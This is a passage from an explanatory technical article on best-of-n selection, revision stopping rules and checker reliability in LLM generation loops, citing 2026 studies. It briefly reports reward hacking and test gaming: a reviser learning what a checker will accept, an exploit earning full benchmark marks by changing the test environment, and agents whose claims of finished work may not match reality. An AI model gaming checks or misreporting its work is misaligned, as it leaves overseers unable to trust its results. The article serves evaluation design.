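∫₀¹ Q(u) × (1 + n ln u) × uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0.

Q(u) is again the average true quality at position u. The left side is the slope of the curve of quality against the number of drafts, so extra drafts stop helping at the solution. The method relies on the theorem that this curve has at most one turning point. For the research summaries, the solution is about 10.2, or ten drafts.

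The calculation takes almost no compute, but labels can be expensive, and the labeled sample has to include the rare faults. A sample of 100 summaries has a 37% chance of containing no invented statistics. In that case, HedgeTune would find no peak, and the developer might conclude that more drafts always help.

Khalaf and colleagues also test soft best-of-n, which usually picks a high-scoring draft but not always the top one. If draft i has score sᵢ, the chance of choosing it is

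exp(λsᵢ) / [exp(λs₁) + … + exp(λsₙ)].

With λ = 0, the choice is random. As λ grows, the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. A moderate λ limits the damage from one overrated draft, but the method sometimes passes over a draft that deserved its high score.

In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 answers to a single prompt and made the scorer misleading only for the top 5%. With about 50 or more drafts, soft selection gave roughly 10% higher true quality than picking the top-scoring draft. In a second experiment, with trained scorers, soft selection reached the peak in quality without the later decline seen with ordinary best-of-n. These results depend on choosing λ well, which again requires some measure of true quality. When the scorer was wrong throughout, the best setting was λ = 0, which ignores the scorer.

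*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering*, the robot study mentioned earlier, independently tested soft selection and found smaller benefits. It compared soft and ordinary selection among 75 possible actions, using a simulator with deliberate errors as the scorer. Soft selection raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% when the simulated robot arm responded too weakly, from 47.8% to 52.2% when it responded too strongly, and only from 44.5% to 45.8% when object positions were noisy. These results are for the better settings among the four tried, and no single setting was best for every kind of error.

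Sriraman and Block propose a simpler method, in which the loop generates N drafts and returns a random one from the top N/M. With 100 drafts and M = 5, it picks at random from the 20 with the highest scores. The method always draws from the same top share, so it doesn't become more selective with every extra draft as ordinary best-of-n does.

The table shows what each method would return from the research summaries. The figures for soft selection and top shares assume a very large set of drafts.

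| Method | Good summaries (%) | Invented statistics (%) | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top score of 10 drafts | 81 | 10 | 70.5 |
| Top score of 256 drafts | 8 | 92 | 15.3 |
| Soft selection, λ = 0.1 | 70 | 16 | 64.8 |
| Random draft from the top fifth | 95 | 5 | 76.5 |
| Random draft from the top tenth | 90 | 10 | 73.0 |
| Random draft from the top hundredth | 0 | 100 | 10.0 |

The last row shows that M must be chosen as carefully as the number of drafts. Sriraman and Block prove that their guarantee on the win rate doesn't weaken as the number of drafts grows, but it does weaken as M grows if the scorer sometimes ranks typical drafts in the wrong order. They report no experiments and acknowledge that the method may be too cautious in practice. The method also uses many drafts for a modest amount of selection.

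A different approach is to lower the scores of unfamiliar drafts. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, train a small network, the predictor, to reproduce the reward model's internal numbers for ordinary drafts. The predictor does this badly when a draft is unusual, so the size of its error serves as a warning. The adjusted score is

score − λ × prediction error.

This method is called caution. Training the predictor requires prompts and sampled drafts but no quality labels, though labels are still needed to choose λ well. Scoring each draft adds computation of about the same order as running the reward model, and the developer needs access to that model's internal numbers.

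Yu and colleagues tested caution with Llama 3.2 3B and up to 512 drafts per problem. They had trained the predictor only on school arithmetic. The table shows accuracy with all 512 drafts.

| Problems | Reward model alone (%) | With the penalty (%) | Penalty alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| Harder mathematics | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| Varied reasoning tasks | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

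On the two harder sets, ignoring the reward model and picking the most familiar-looking draft worked best. This suggests the reward model performed very poorly there, and a developer would probably gain more by replacing it.

Part of the benefit may also come from demoting answers in the wrong format. In one example, the reward model's top choice among 1,000 was a long, wrong answer that was not in the required format, and the penalty moved it to 996th place. A one-line format check could also have rejected it.

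Caution can miss a fault that looks ordinary, such as a plausible invented statistic, and it can penalise a good draft for being original. In a revision loop, the predictor's training data should include ordinary revisions, or the predictor may treat the normal effects of revising as warning signs.

### Deciding whether to revise again

The audit gives averages across many tasks, but the loop has to decide whether to revise each draft. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) combines the fix rate f and the break rate b with a checker's votes. The loop revises only while the estimated chance that the current draft is right is below the break-even level, f/(f + b).

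Suppose the checker accepts 80% of right drafts and 20% of wrong ones, and 60% of first drafts are right. The odds that a draft is right start at 60 to 40, or 1.5. Each acceptance multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each rejection multiplies them by 0.2/0.8 = 1/4. If a revision fixes f = 40% of wrong drafts and breaks b = 10% of right ones, it breaks even when the draft has an 80% chance of being right.

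| Votes from three checks | Odds | Chance the draft is right | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 accept, 1 rejects | 6 | 86% | stop |
| 1 accepts, 2 reject | 0.375 | 27% | revise |

If the loop revises the second draft, the estimate rises to 54% before any new votes. The calculation assumes that the votes err independently.

Wu and colleagues estimate f and b from at most 300 pairs of drafts, labelled before and after revision. They estimate the checker's error rates from repeated votes, without labels. This fails when the checker can barely tell right drafts from wrong ones. In that case, they recommend keeping the current draft unless a new one wins by a clear margin.

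On a deliberately hard version of a school arithmetic test, the stopping rule scored 60.6 points higher than five compulsory rounds of revision, while averaging only 0.72 rounds. But revision made up to 94% of correct drafts wrong in some runs, so five compulsory rounds was an easy rule to beat. A developer should also compare the stopping rule with keeping the first draft.

### False acceptances add up

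A checker that looks accurate on one draft can be unreliable over a long loop. Suppose it wrongly accepts 2% of wrong drafts, and the loop stops at the first acceptance. If the loop produces 20 wrong drafts and the checker's errors are independent, the chance of at least one false acceptance is

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%.

With 100 wrong drafts, the chance that the checker accepts at least one is 87% if the drafts are independent. Real revisions aren't independent. The risk is lower if the loop keeps submitting nearly the same draft, and higher if the reviser learns from each rejection what the checker will accept.

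*Verification Mirage* (2026) measured this in a five-turn loop that answered questions about medical images. In 87.67% of the cases that started with a wrong answer, the checker falsely accepted a wrong answer at some point. A redesigned checker cut the rate to 42.72%, which is still far too high for a medical tool.

Filtering with the same checker doesn't solve the problem. In the robot study, a filter removed every action the simulator predicted to be unsafe. The number of unsafe actions that got through rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75, because more candidates gave the simulator more chances to be wrong.

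*Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut, 2026) limits the total risk with e-values. An e-value measures evidence and averages at most 1 when the draft is wrong. A wrong draft therefore has at most a 1 in 20 chance of an e-value of 20 or more, and at most a 1 in 200 chance of 200 or more.

Suppose a loop can run for 20 rounds, and the developer will tolerate a 10% chance of accepting a wrong draft. Splitting that risk equally across the rounds allows 0.5% for each, so the loop accepts the first draft whose e-value reaches 200. The total risk is at most 10%, no matter how much each draft depends on earlier ones.

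To calculate the e-values, the method uses past runs of the same loop in which someone has labelled every draft right or wrong. For a draft in round 7, it takes the scores of the m wrong drafts from round 7 of those runs. Let L be an estimate of how many times likelier the new score is for a right draft than for a wrong one, and let L₁ to Lₘ be the same estimates for the past wrong drafts. The e-value is

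E = (m + 1) × L / (L + L₁ + … + Lₘ).

If the new draft is wrong, it is just one of m + 1 wrong drafts. Its expected share of the total is 1/(m + 1), so E averages 1. With 99 past wrong drafts whose estimates add up to 40, and L = 10 for the new draft, E is 100 × 10/50 = 20.

E can't exceed m + 1, so it can't reach a threshold of 200 with fewer than 199 past wrong drafts for that round. Hegazy and colleagues therefore use a second group of labelled runs to find how far they can relax the threshold without exceeding the permitted risk. In a simulation with 100 runs for the e-values and 500 for this adjustment, the error rate was 8.2%, against a limit of 10%.

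They also tested the method on protein design, where a fast model scored each design and AlphaFold 3, a slower and more accurate model, supplied the labels. The test used 300 labelled runs of 30 rounds for each of two design systems. The labels were AlphaFold 3's predictions rather than laboratory results, so the test shows how well the method controls errors measured against those predictions.

The guarantee limits the chance that a run accepts a wrong draft, calculated over all runs, including those that accept nothing. If a loop accepts a draft in only 20% of its runs, half of those drafts could be wrong and the loop would still meet a 10% limit. Developers should therefore also measure the error rate among accepted drafts. When the loop can accept several drafts per run, the guarantee limits the share of a run's accepted drafts that are wrong, averaged over all runs, and a run that accepts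 nothing counts as zero.

The labelled runs must also represent the runs on which the developer will use the method. A new model, a new prompt or a different mix of tasks can make them unrepresentative. The method is therefore most practical for a loop that runs often in a stable setting and has an accurate but expensive test to produce the labels.

Smaller projects can use simpler limits. Stopping after five wrong drafts reduces the risk in the first example from 33% to just under 10%. A second checker also helps if its errors are independent of the first's. If the second checker accepts 10% of wrong drafts, the two together accept 0.2%, and the risk over 20 drafts falls to about 4%.

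### When there is no independent measure

Many tasks come without tests or an answer key. A model can write a checker, but the checker needs testing too. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, built a system that writes checkers from the task description and starting files, without seeing a solution. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement with official verdicts was 0.79 on customer-service tasks and 0.47 on command-line tasks.

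The working checkers erred mainly by rejecting correct solutions, which in a loop would lead to unnecessary revisions. Zhang and colleagues test each new checker on an answer known to be wrong, such as the untouched starting files, and have the model rewrite the checker if that answer passes. Developers can do the same and also test the checker on an answer known to be right. The checker should also rely on evidence that the agent can't easily fake. For example, the database is better evidence that a booking was cancelled than the agent's message saying so.

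Official tests can also be wrong. Zhang and colleagues report that 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified still accepted wrong repairs a year after an expert review. In another case, an exploit got full marks on three benchmarks without solving any task, because the tests ran in an environment that the agent could change.

People can often judge work that software can't. They should compare the first draft with the returned one in random order, without knowing which is which. In 50 comparisons with a clear preference, the returned draft would have to win at least 33 for luck to be an unlikely explanation. That many comparisons might take an afternoon for short replies, but weeks for long reports.

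For some work, such as a ten-year forecast, even experts can't tell at the time which draft is better. Software can check that the forecast's sources exist and its figures add up, and a developer can plant errors to see whether the judge notices them. These checks find particular faults, but they can't establish that revision improved the forecast. For such work, the developer should generate few drafts, revise only to fix a specific fault, and present the score as the judge's opinion.
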